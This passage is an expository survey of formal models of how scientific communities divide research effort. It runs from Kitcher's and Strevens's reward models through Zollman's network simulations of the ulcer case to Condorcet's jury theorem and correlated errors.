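So far the first person to try a method has added the most. Kitcher thought this might be unrealistic, since some methods achieve little until enough people are working on them. He therefore tried an S-shaped return function, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again until it reaches its ceiling. If S is the number of people a method needs to reach its ceiling and x is n/S, the function is

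p(n) = p(3x² − 2x³)

for n up to S, and simply p after that. If the community has at least 2S members, it can bring both methods to their ceilings. If it has fewer than that but more than S, dividing may still be best. With S members or fewer, everyone should use the better method.

Prize-seekers can maintain a good split under these conditions, but they may never reach it. Suppose the ceilings are still 0.5 and 0.3, there are ten chemists, and each method needs three people to reach its ceiling. If all ten use X-rays, each has a 5 percent chance of the prize. One who switches to guesswork has a 7.8 percent chance, so somebody switches. With 100 chemists and methods that need 30 people each, a chemist on X-rays has a 0.5 percent chance when everyone uses them. The first to switch would have only a 0.1 percent chance, because one person can do very little with a method that needs 30, so nobody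 switches. The community's chance of success stays at 0.5, although a split of 63 on X-rays and 37 on guesswork would raise it to 0.8 and would be stable.

Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. In his example, one laboratory is big enough to bring the neglected method to its ceiling. In the community of 100, a much smaller group would be enough. If six chemists moved together, each would have a 0.52 percent chance of the prize, slightly better than before. The next chemist to join them would have a 0.59 percent chance, against 0.53 percent if she stayed on X-rays, and others would then follow one at a time until 37 people had moved. Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible.

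### From methods back to theories

Kitcher applies the same approach to phlogiston, with stronger assumptions. One of two theories is true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and both currently have unsolved problems. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains u₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses u₁. If the community divides its effort and only one theory overcomes its problems, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. If neither does, it gains nothing. Kitcher makes the admittedly optimistic assumption that a false theory never overcomes all its problems.

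Let p be the chance that the true theory will overcome its problems if enough people work on it. Dividing is then worth pu₂, and putting everyone on the likelier theory is worth (q₁ − q₂)u₁. So the community should divide if

pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

On the morning of April 23, 1787, q₁ − q₂ was 0.02. Even if u₂ was only half of u₁, chemists should have divided between the rival theories as long as p was more than 4 percent. Ambition can again produce this division if each scientist wants to be remembered as an early champion of the winning theory.

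Kitcher did not claim that his models vindicated science as it is. They leave out differences in talent and fix the number of scientists in advance. He also thought it would be very surprising if institutions that grew up for other purposes turned out to be the best possible.

### Strevens on the priority rule

Kitcher showed that a prize could help spread scientists across rival approaches. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, made the stronger claim that the priority rule distributes researchers better than other ways of rewarding them. Strevens treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to allocate resources among research programs, and judges it by how much society benefits.

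Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, says the priority rule makes scientists balance two considerations. A scientist who wants to be first needs a project that is likely to succeed, which draws her toward the strongest one. But she also needs to beat the others working on it, which draws her toward projects that few others are pursuing.

One rival scheme, which Strevens calls Marge, rewards scientists according to how much they add to their own project's chance of success. In the example with 20 chemists, Marge would put 13 on X-rays and 7 on guesswork, which is the optimum if only one method can succeed, as Kitcher assumes. If both can succeed, a second discovery of the same structure is worth little, but Marge still rewards it. The weaker project then gets too many people, because the stronger project more often makes the weaker one's success redundant.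 For instance, if the two methods succeed or fail independently, the optimum is 14 and 6, but Marge still gives 13 and 7. The priority rule shifts people toward the stronger project, and Strevens found that this brings the community closer to the optimum.

The shift can also be much too large. Suppose that a coin toss decides which method was first when both succeed and that, as in Kitcher's model, everyone using the winning method has an equal chance of the prize. The 20 chemists will then settle at 19 and 1. Their chance of success is 0.442, barely better than the 0.432 they would have if they all used X-rays. The best division would give them 0.461, and Marge would give them 0.460. Kitcher wrote that allowing both methods to succeed would only complicate the algebra and lead to qualitatively similar conclusions. The chemists do still divide in this example, but only one tries the other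 method.

Competition may also make scientists hurry. Kitcher's chemists choose what to work on but not when to publish. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2020) models scientists who decide how long to let a project mature. Waiting longer improves the work but increases the risk that somebody else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects most and do them worst. Not all scientists compete this way. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that about 20 percent of the protein structures in Hill and Stein's sample came from federally funded groups whose mission, unlike that of university laboratories, was to solve a wide array of structures. Their funders had in effect decided how to spread the work.

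### Do scientists know enough to divide themselves?

The prize-seeking chemists knew how many people were using each method and how likely each method was to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that real scientists seldom know either. They hear about the work of people in their own laboratory, people nearby and people they already know, and they disagree about which projects are promising.

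To find out how much this matters, Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a hard one, with Marge as the reward scheme. The projects had the same maximum chance of success, but the hard one needed more people to reach it. When everyone could see everyone else, the results matched Strevens's. A small community worked only on the easy project, and in a large enough community most people worked on the hard one.

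Muldoon and Weisberg then placed the scientists at random on a surface of 35 by 35 units and let each see only those within a certain distance. When that distance was about 24 units, everybody could see the whole community. At 12 units or less, a majority chose the easy project, which was a serious mistake for a community of that size. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the hard project. A scientist who sees only twenty colleagues acts as if the community had twenty members, and a community of twenty should do the easy project first.

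In another set of simulations, scientists could all see each other but disagreed about how easy the projects were, which did less damage. The true easiness scores were 0.02 and 0.03, and scientists' beliefs varied around them. When the beliefs had a standard deviation of 0.02, as large as the hard project's score, 7 percent of scientists were on the wrong project. This rose to nearly 12 percent when the difference between the projects was larger. When scientists could see only some of the others and also disagreed about easiness, the errors sometimes partly canceled out, because some scientists underestimated how hard the hard project was and chose it.

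Muldoon and Weisberg did not simulate the priority rule in these conditions, but they expect it to make things worse. The rule already draws scientists toward the project with the higher chance of success, and ignorance does the same, so the project less likely to succeed could end up with nobody working on it.

Kitcher had anticipated part of this objection. He replied that scientists have a rough sense of when too many people are using a method, and that the exact probabilities in his model idealize this sense, just as philosophers routinely idealize judgments about evidence. A rough sense is probably enough to cope with disagreement about the odds, since such disagreement did little harm in the simulations. It helps less when a scientist has no idea how many people are working on the problem. Muldoon and Weisberg considered letting their scientists estimate the total from the colleagues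 they can see, but rejected this because people mostly know others who do similar work, and because nobody has a good count of a field's active researchers. Still, a scientist who sees twenty colleagues surely knows that there are others, and the simulated scientists behaved as if there were none. The collapse below 7 units is therefore probably worse than anything that would happen in a real field.

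They also question whether the odds mean anything. They argue that phlogiston chemistry had no chance of discovering how chemical reactions work, and that the researchers who thought DNA carried heredity were certain to be right. On this view, any probability between zero and one only describes what scientists are willing to bet. Kitcher suggested that a method's odds could come from its record on many similar molecules. This works well for X-ray crystallography, but a new theory has no such record.

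### Competition in the history of science

The discovery of the structure of DNA resembles Kitcher's fable but fits his model badly. Nickelsen (2021), in *Cooperative Division of Cognitive Labour*, points out that James Watson and Francis Crick built models because they lacked the skills for crystallography, not because they thought too many people were using X-rays and decided to take a long shot. Their model also relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data, which Nickelsen says they had stolen.

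Nickelsen tested the idea on the history of research into photosynthesis, the process by which plants use light to make carbohydrates. She did find a division of labor. In 1843 Justus von Liebig proposed that plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar step by step, through a series of acids. In 1870 Adolf von Baeyer proposed instead that plants reduce carbon dioxide to formaldehyde in one large step and then build sugar from it. Other chemists offered further proposals over the next decades, but these were only partly rivals. The chemists often reused parts of each other's schemes, and all the later schemes included Baeyer's idea that formaldehyde becomes sugar.

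The prize was not clear either. Groups in Britain, the United States, the Netherlands and Germany all contributed to the discovery, around 1960, that photosynthesis uses two separate light reactions, and historians have credited different people with it. Nickelsen writes that either nobody discovered how photosynthesis works or everybody did. Kitcher's model requires a single goal, a free choice among approaches and a fixed amount of credit, so that one scientist's gain is another's loss. Nickelsen finds each of these conditions plausible but thinks they do not usually occur together in science.

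De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, challenge the assumption that scientists prefer approaches that few others are pursuing. Anyone who competes for a prize has to share other people's view of which problems matter and what counts as a solution. They call such a shared view a standard, and compare it to a computer operating system, which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A scientist may want few rivals on her particular problem, but she wants many colleagues who think the problem is important, because they can cooperate with her and they make the prize bigger. Competition can therefore spread scientists over the problems within one school of thought while the schools themselves grow or shrink as scientists imitate one another. Kitcher's chemists all agreed about what they were looking for, so this is a serious difficulty for his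 argument in cases where scientists do not agree, as with phlogiston and the new chemistry.

### Followers and mavericks on an epistemic landscape

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) wanted a model in which scientists learn what is promising only by doing research. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, they describe a research topic as a map. Each place on the map is an approach, a particular combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory. Neighboring places are similar approaches, and height represents the importance of the truths an approach will uncover. The map has 101 by 101 squares, and its edges join so that nobody can walk off it. Most of it is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. The scientists start at random places on the flat ground and cannot see the hills in advance.

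Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientists. Controls ignore everyone else. They keep going while the ground rises, and if it falls they step back and turn in a random direction. Followers search the eight squares around them for a higher one that somebody has already visited, and move there. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited, and turn back if the ground falls.

| | Groups of 10 that found both peaks | Share of the hills that groups of 400 explored |
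|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 0.24 after 500 cycles |
| Followers | 0% | 0.17 after 1,000 cycles |
| Mavericks | 99% | 0.90 after 200 cycles |

Ten mavericks needed 80 cycles on average to find both peaks, while the groups of controls that found both needed 6,075. Followers did badly because most of them circled on the flat ground, along their own trails or each other's, and never reached a hill. Some of those who reached a hill got stuck behind other followers partway up.

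Followers did better when mavericks were present. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the explored share of the hills from 0.17 to 0.28, in half the time. Followers contributed to this increase, since the same ten mavericks raised the share by less when there were only 100 followers. The mavericks left trails that led followers to new ground.

In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, communities made up only of mavericks did best. They still concluded that the best community is a mixture of a few mavericks and many followers. To reach that conclusion, they had to assume that mavericks' research costs more, because mavericks cannot borrow equipment and techniques from people who have already used an approach. That may well be true, but the model does not include costs.

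### The errors in the landscape model

Six years later Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, noticed that the controls had done suspiciously badly. They tried scientists who walk in a straight line whatever the terrain. In 5,000 simulations, ten such scientists found both peaks 99.8 percent of the time, in an average of 1,855 cycles. They also tried scientists who wander at random on flat ground and go uphill once they reach a hill. These found both peaks 98.9 percent of the time and took 249 cycles on average, about 24 times faster than the controls.

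The cause was a mistake in the program. According to the published article, a control on flat ground should mostly walk straight ahead. In the article, the control checks whether a square is more important than the previous one, but in the code it checked whether the square was at least as important. On flat ground this was always true, which sent the control to the wrong instruction, and it stood still 98 percent of the time. Alexander and his colleagues found errors in the code for two of the three kinds of scientist, and concluded that these produced most of the apparent benefit of diversity. They could find the errors because Weisberg and Muldoon had made the code available.

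Weisberg and Muldoon reported an average of 80 cycles for mavericks, which is still much better than the random walkers' 249, so looking for untried approaches may be a good way to search this particular map. But Alexander and his colleagues found that a community whose members all search the same way can do better than a mixed one. They also built more rugged maps, with many dimensions and an overall shape that the simulated scientists could not make out. Learning from others and dividing the labor helped on these maps only under particular conditions. It may be impossible to know whether a real topic meets those conditions.

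Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also rejects the original model but defends the intuitive idea behind it, that some scientists should find fruitful new areas while others explore those areas thoroughly. She argues that implausible modeling choices led Weisberg and Muldoon to conclude instead that everybody should be a maverick. In her own landscape model, dividing the work this way does bring the expected benefits, with one restriction. The answer therefore depends on the landscape and the rules for moving across it, and Weisberg and Muldoon did not base their landscape on any actual field of research.

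## How slower communication can keep a correct minority view alive

Kitcher's chemists knew each method's odds of success before they chose, but real researchers revise their estimates as results come in. One impressive study can persuade a whole field to abandon an approach. Such a study led researchers to abandon, for about 25 years, the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

### Palmer's thousand biopsies

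Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. Other researchers began to suspect excess acid at about the same time. Both theories had some evidence for decades. Several researchers saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people, dogs and cats, and from 1915 doctors relieved ulcer symptoms with antacids. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of biopsies (small tissue samples) from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in any of them and concluded that earlier researchers had seen contamination.

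Palmer had used a Gram stain, which shows this bacterium poorly. A silver stain would have shown it much better, but it would have been an odd choice because researchers used silver mainly on nerve tissue. Nearly everyone who read his large and careful study stopped looking for bacteria. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, by all reports with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him.

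By 1978 gastroenterologists were reporting that acid-reducing drugs controlled ulcers only while patients took them. The next year Robin Warren used a silver stain and saw the bacteria. He and Barry Marshall met with disbelief, mostly because their colleagues still accepted Palmer's conclusion. In frustration, Marshall drank a solution containing the bacterium, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other researchers then repeated the pair's work and were persuaded, and Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

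The philosopher Kevin Zollman, who made this case well known in social epistemology, does not think the scientists behaved unreasonably. If the acid theory had been right, they would have been wise to trust a big study over a few weaker reports. But he thinks Palmer's study had too much influence. If fewer scientists had read it, some might have kept looking for bacteria. He used a model to find out when a community does better if its members hear less about each other's results.

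### Scientists as gamblers

A gambler choosing between two slot machines has to play each one to learn how often it pays, and every coin she puts into the worse machine costs her money. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit," slang for a slot machine. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman treats scientists as gamblers who can watch some of the others play. He took the model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who had compared it to African farmers deciding whether to try a new seed.

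Suppose everybody knows that an old treatment cures half of all patients. A new treatment cures either 50.1 percent or 49.9 percent, and nobody knows which. Each researcher starts with a randomly chosen probability that the new treatment is better. She gives 1,000 patients the new treatment if her probability is above 0.5, and the old one otherwise. She then updates her probability by Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, and chooses again.

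The rule is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability that the new treatment is better divided by the probability that it is worse. If k of n patients recover on the new treatment,

new odds = old odds × (0.501/0.499)^(2k − n)

A researcher who starts at 0.52 has odds of 1.083. If 485 of her 1,000 patients recover, the exponent is −30 and her odds fall to 0.961, a probability of 0.49, so she goes back to the old treatment. Because the treatments are so similar, fewer than 500 patients will recover in about 46 percent of rounds even if the new treatment is better.

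The researchers in Zollman's model never use the treatment they currently think is worse, even to learn about it. Zollman considers this realistic because scientists earn grants and promotion for present success, and each would rather leave unpromising experiments to others. The model's researchers already know how well the old treatment works, so they learn nothing new from using it. If they all go back to it, their beliefs stop changing and they never discover a mistake.

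Zollman's researchers see each other's data, unlike the players in the marble game. They can still all reach the wrong conclusion, because their beliefs determine which data they collect. A group that votes on a fixed body of evidence could not go wrong in this way.

### One unlucky round

Zollman gives an example with four researchers, A, B, C and D, in which the new treatment is better than the old one. C and D believe it is better and try it, while A and B use the old one. C and D each get a slightly discouraging result, which has a 40 percent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

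The table gives each researcher's probability that the new treatment is better. In the last column, which extends Zollman's example, the researchers stand in a ring in the order A, C, B, D. Each sees only her own results and those of her two neighbors. C and D are on opposite sides, so they do not see each other's results.

| | Before | After, if everyone shares | After, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
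| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone shares their results and both are discouraging, all four end up below 0.5 and nobody tries the new treatment again. Each result has a 0.4 chance of being discouraging, so this happens 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

In the ring, D has seen only one bad result and carries on. If her next three results are encouraging, her neighbor B's confidence in the new treatment will rise to 0.59 and B will start using it too, and C will then see B's results. D will still give up if the discouraging results she sees from this point on ever outnumber the encouraging ones. The chance of that is at most two thirds, so the better treatment has at least a one in three chance of winning in the end, compared with no chance when everyone shared.

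### Cycles, wheels and complete networks

Zollman compared three ways of connecting a community. In the cycle, researchers form a ring and see only their two neighbors' results. The wheel is a cycle in which one researcher also exchanges results with everyone. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. He simulated each network 10,000 times at each of several sizes, and the new treatment was always better than the old one. He counted a run as a success when every researcher was more than 99.99 percent sure that the new treatment was better, and as a failure when they had all gone back to the old one.

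The cycle succeeded most often and the complete network least often. With ten researchers, their success rates were about 97 and 89 percent, with the wheel in between. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle. Larger complete networks were faster because each round brought everyone more data, while larger cycles were slower because results had further to travel.

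Bad luck for the researcher at the wheel's hub can mislead everybody. Bala and Goyal had proved something similar for infinitely many people standing in a line. Under mild assumptions these people always find the truth, but they can fail if a "royal family" whom everyone watches is added. Zollman found that removing the hub's special position does not help if the researchers all watch each other instead. He then simulated every possible network of three to six people. Among the networks of six, sparser ones did better, and density (the share of possible connections that exist) was the best predictor of success. How unequally the connections were distributed made no difference.

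When the new treatment gave disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched treatments in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, she was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round in the complete network as in the most reliable one. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few connections that removing any one of them would have split the group in two.

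These success rates apply only when the new treatment is better. If the old one is better, researchers in every network eventually settle on it, but those in a sparse network take longer. So in a field where most new ideas turn out worse than the old ones, slow communication would often delay the right conclusion and seldom help researchers reach it.

### Stubbornness as a substitute

In 2010 Zollman published a second version, in which researchers are unsure about both treatments and can learn about either. Each researcher's belief about a treatment depends on two numbers, α and β, which act as counts of imaginary past cures and failures. She expects the treatment to work in a share α/(α + β) of cases. After seeing s real cures among n patients, she adds s to α and n − s to β.

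A researcher can still get stuck with the worse treatment. Suppose two treatments really cure 80 and 75 percent of patients, but she expects 25 percent from the first and 75 percent from the second. She will use the second, find that it works as well as she expected, and never learn how good the first one is. The three networks ranked in the same order as before when the starting values of α and β were small, between 0 and 4.

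Larger starting values of α and β make a researcher more stubborn. Say two researchers both expect a treatment to cure half of patients, but one starts with α and β of 2 and the other with 2,000. After both see 480 cures in 1,000 patients, the first expects a cure rate of 48 percent and the second expects 49.6 percent.

Zollman raised the maximum starting value in steps, in communities of seven. At a maximum of about 3,000, the cycle, the wheel and the complete network did almost equally well. At 7,000, the complete network was by far the best. Its members saw all the data but needed a lot of it before they gave up on a treatment, so both treatments got a long trial. In the cycle, equally stubborn researchers saw too little data to change their minds, and many of these communities had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

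Limited information and stubbornness each help a research community, but together they do harm because disagreement can last too long. Communities need what Zollman called transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for researchers to test each one properly and then gives way to agreement. He remarks that if ulcer researchers had been both uninformed and dogmatic, they might still be arguing about whether acid or bacteria cause ulcers.

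The idea that science needs some stubborn people is older than Zollman's simulations. Karl Popper wrote that a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress, and in Kitcher's history of chemistry, Priestley helped by defending phlogiston for too long. Zollman found in his simulations that the right amount of dogmatism depends on how much the scientists hear from each other.

### How hard the problem has to be

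Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) noticed that Zollman had always made the two treatments almost equally good. They varied the success rates and the number of patients in his first model, tried communities of up to 100 people, and ran each setting at least 10,000 times. They call the cycle's advantage over the complete network the Zollman effect.

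The table gives the results for ten researchers with 1,000 patients each. The middle columns, calculated from Bayes' rule, show why the effect disappears so quickly.

| Cure rate of the new treatment | Rounds in which it cures fewer than half | Effect of an average round on the odds | Cycle's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | × 1.008 | about 8 points |
| 51% | 25% | × 2.2 | under 2 points |
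| 52.5% or more | 5% or less | × 150 or more | none |

At 50.1 percent, a researcher learns almost nothing from one round, and a run of bad luck can outweigh everything she has learned. One average round is enough to convince nearly anyone when the rate is 52.5 percent. Zollman had written that the order of the three networks stays the same whatever the settings. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse, but they detected no difference in success over most of the range they tried.

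The effect is larger when researchers treat fewer patients per round, because small samples mislead more often. Large communities benefit little from slow communication, because they have so much data that they seldom go wrong even when they communicate quickly. With 100 researchers and a cure rate of 50.1 percent, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20, a delay few people would accept for a gain of less than one percentage point.

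The ulcer case fits the model less well than it seems to. The model assumes that the two treatments are nearly equal, but antibiotics cured ulcers that antacids only controlled. In the model a misleading result is also a fluke, and anyone who repeats the experiment will probably do better. Palmer's error came from his stain, so readers who repeated his study with the same stain on another thousand patients would probably have missed the bacteria again. The case does resemble the model in one respect, because researchers stopped testing a theory after a single study. Limiting the circulation of Palmer's paper would have helped only if somebody who hadn't read it had thought of using a silver stain.

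Whether less communication helps also depends on other assumptions about scientists. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. The cycle does better when they do this rarely and the complete network does better when they do it often, though both differences shrink as the problem gets easier. More communication is also better in a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which some members are biased and only want to persuade the others.

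Rosenstock and her colleagues conclude that people should worry less about too much communication in real science, because nobody knows which real communities resemble the modelled ones where it did harm. They accept that good science needs transient diversity, a result that held up in all the models they discuss. But they object to slowing communication as a remedy, because the harm appears when communities and samples are small and theories are hard to tell apart, which is when scientists most need all the data they can get. They would rather have researchers who keep testing both theories, or a rule about how much data a field must collect before it accepts or rejects a theory.

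This is a strong objection to slow communication as a policy, but a weaker one to Zollman's explanation of how a field can go wrong, because researchers probably spend much of their time on questions where the evidence is thin. Nobody has measured how often real problems are that hard.

### Bias, distrust and money

Rosenstock and her colleagues wanted researchers who keep testing an unpopular theory. People may do this for bad reasons, such as confirmation bias, which leads them to pay more attention to evidence that fits what they already believe. In the example with four researchers, if D ignored C's discouraging result because she disagreed with it, she would go on using the new treatment even in a complete network. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2024) put people with this bias into network models and found that moderate confirmation bias often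 makes the group better at finding the truth. Their teaching chapter *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2* (2026), which uses a simpler version of the model, attributes this to slower learning.

A stronger confirmation bias hurts the group because it can split researchers into camps that listen only to evidence for their own side, and the wrong camp may never change its mind. The stubbornness in Zollman's model is less dangerous in this respect. A stubborn researcher still counts all the evidence, so enough of it will eventually persuade her.

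Modelers have found similar benefits when groups within a community distrust or ignore one another. In his survey *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman points out that all these mechanisms delay agreement, and he warns, citing Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor, that some of them are particularly likely to polarize a community. They would also make poor policies, because no university will train its students to be biased, and a scientist whose colleagues ignore her suffers an injustice even if her field learns more as a result.

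A more practical option is for a research funder to give most of its money to the theory that looks best and reserve a small share for others. This imitates a good strategy for a single gambler, who usually plays the machine with the best record but occasionally tries another. Suppose that each of the four researchers in Zollman's example tried the treatment she thought worse in one round out of twenty. At least one of them would then use the abandoned treatment in about 19 percent of rounds and report the result to everybody. The community could recover from its bad luck without withholding results from anyone.

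But funders do not control everything, because businesses pay for about 72 percent of research and development in the United States and choose their own projects. A laboratory with expensive specialized equipment can't switch theories whenever a grant runs out, so a funder may need to support a few laboratories on the unpopular side for a long time. Their members will probably make fewer discoveries and would need some compensation. Reviewers also tend to prefer safe, familiar proposals. A funder could counter this by rejecting the weak proposals and holding a lottery among the rest, with better odds for the more promising ones.

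A further limit in medicine is that doctors may ethically enroll patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better. Once almost every doctor believes a treatment is worse, they may not be allowed to test it, even if they are wrong. While experts still disagree, a funder can pay each side to test the treatment it prefers.

### From simulated scientists to real people

In 2007, the year Zollman published his first model, David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of problem. In their model, a solution is a list of yes-or-no choices, and the value of one choice depends on others. Twenty choices give more than a million possible solutions. People look for better ones by changing one choice at a time or by copying the solution of someone they can see.

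A made-up example with two yes-or-no choices shows how copying can go wrong. Yes-yes scores 8, no-no scores 5, and the two mixed solutions score 3. Someone at no-no is stuck, because changing either choice alone lowers the score. Someone at yes-no has a lower score but is one step from the best solution. She may find it if she works alone, but if she first sees her neighbor's 5 and copies that solution, she will be stuck too. Lazer and Friedman found that well-connected groups improve quickly at first, while sparsely connected groups take longer but end up with better solutions.

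How well a group does depends a lot on how its members copy each other. In Lazer and Friedman's model, people copy the best solution they can see. If they instead copy a random solution that is better than their own, they explore more solutions, and even a densely connected group usually finds good ones. The group improves more slowly at first, but nobody has to withhold their solutions.

Mason, Jones and Goldstone gave people a similar problem in 2008. Participants searched for the options with the highest payoffs while watching what their neighbors tried. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, the less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult. Zollman lists several later experiments, including one by Derex and Boyd in 2016, and concludes that limiting information can sometimes improve a group's performance by making its members' behavior more diverse.

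Other results favor fast communication. In an online experiment published in 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search for the best spot on a map. They had designed the map to have the features that were supposed to favor slow communication, but the groups in which information traveled fast still did better. Zollman's survey lists this experiment among those where limited information helped, although the experiment's main result was the opposite.

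In a 2015 study by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson, participants made estimates and revised them after seeing other people's, with no new evidence to look for. In one experiment, groups whose members saw only some of the others' estimates made smaller errors than groups whose members saw all of them. The standard model of such a task, in which people average their neighbors' opinions, predicts that the fully connected groups would be among the most accurate. So limited communication can help even when nobody has to choose what to test, and Zollman's model does not explain why.

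None of these experiments closely resembles the situation of the ulcer researchers. In the search tasks, the problem is that people settle too early for a decent solution, whereas Palmer's readers believed something false about the theory they gave up. Participants also spend only a short time on a puzzle, while scientists spend years on a theory and have careers that depend on it. Zollman mentions that Wisdom and Goldstone found that people's habits of imitation are extremely complex and change over time and with the setting. This may partly explain why the experiments disagree.

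### Slow communication and the norm of sharing

If the members of a community shared every finding immediately, as Merton's norm of communalism requires, they would form a complete network. In Zollman's simulations, complete networks fail more often than the other networks. Zollman writes that "when we want accuracy above all else", we should prefer communities whose members are more isolated.

This advice would be difficult to act on. Journals could publish more slowly, or universities could pay for fewer conferences, but that would delay good results as well as misleading ones, and nobody can tell the two apart in advance. Each scientist also has good reason to read everything she can, since isolation helps the group by leaving its members less well informed.

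Scientists who choose to keep secrets may not help the wider scientific community. In simulations where a small group of industrial researchers reads everybody's papers and publishes nothing, that group learns the truth more often. The other scientists have less evidence, so they spend longer testing unpromising options, and the secretive group learns from those tests. Only that group benefits, and the scientists who shared may settle on the worse theory. A legal duty to publish industrial findings after a fixed period would spread the benefit, though it might make companies less willing to pay for the research.

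Zollman's model also leaves out the scrutiny of methods, which is a large part of the purpose of sharing. His researchers receive each other's results but never ask how they were obtained. A reader of Palmer's paper could have asked whether a Gram stain would show the bacteria if they were there. Nobody seems to have pressed that question hard enough at the time, but only scientists who knew of the study could have asked it. If the most harmful errors come from faulty methods rather than bad luck, keeping studies from potential critics could let those errors persist.

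Kitcher's model suggests a way to keep both the norm and the variety, because its prize-seeking chemists divided between the two methods even though they knew everything about each other's work. Zollman sees an advantage in his own model, where scientists always work on what they think best, while Kitcher's have to work on something they believe is probably wrong. But Zollman's scientists stay divided only while some of them are missing information.

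What scientists tell each other may also matter. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated 16 chemists choosing between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning. Eight could observe only how much gas a burning substance takes up, and the other eight only how its mass changes. When they told each other what each theory predicted but not which one they favored, the gas observers came to prefer phlogiston and the mass observers preferred oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favored each theory, both groups chose oxygen. In this case, withholding their preferences preserved a minority view that was wrong. The evidence on mass distinguished the theories much better, and the gas observers could benefit from it only by hearing how much it had convinced the others.

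Scientists sometimes work in isolation first and share their results afterward. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration, which made images of a black hole from radio data, divided its imaging work among four teams. They used different methods and compared their pictures only when all of them had finished. All four were working toward the same image, so the isolation was meant to keep one team's mistake from spreading to the others, whereas slow communication in Zollman's model keeps a rival theory in use. Because the teams eventually shared everything, their temporary silence is much easier to reconcile with communalism than a permanently sparse network is.

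## When many judgements are better than one, and what shared errors do to them

The four imaging teams of the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately because agreement is better evidence when the people who agree have not influenced each other. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about how much more reliable a group can be than its members. The theorem assumes that the members' errors are independent, which is seldom true of researchers in one field.

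### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that one member's being right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. (The group needs an odd number of members, so that it cannot tie.)

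If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, because the number who are right rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority.

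The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less reliable than a single judge when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 101 judges is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) extends the result to judges who are not equally good. If their average chance of being right is below one half, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong.

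### Questions that mislead everybody

Questions that are hard for one judge are often hard for the others. Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time on four fifths of all questions, but only 20 percent of the time on the rest, where the evidence is misleading. Each is still right 60 percent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Number of judges | Equally reliable on every question | Misled on one fifth of questions |
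|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

On the misleading questions, each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority in a large group is almost always wrong. Adding judges can't raise the majority's accuracy above about 80 percent. The damage hardly appears in small groups, and a test of three-judge panels would show no difference.

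A small correlation is enough to produce this ceiling. The judges in the right-hand column have a correlation of only 0.17, where 0 means that two judges' successes are unrelated and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together.

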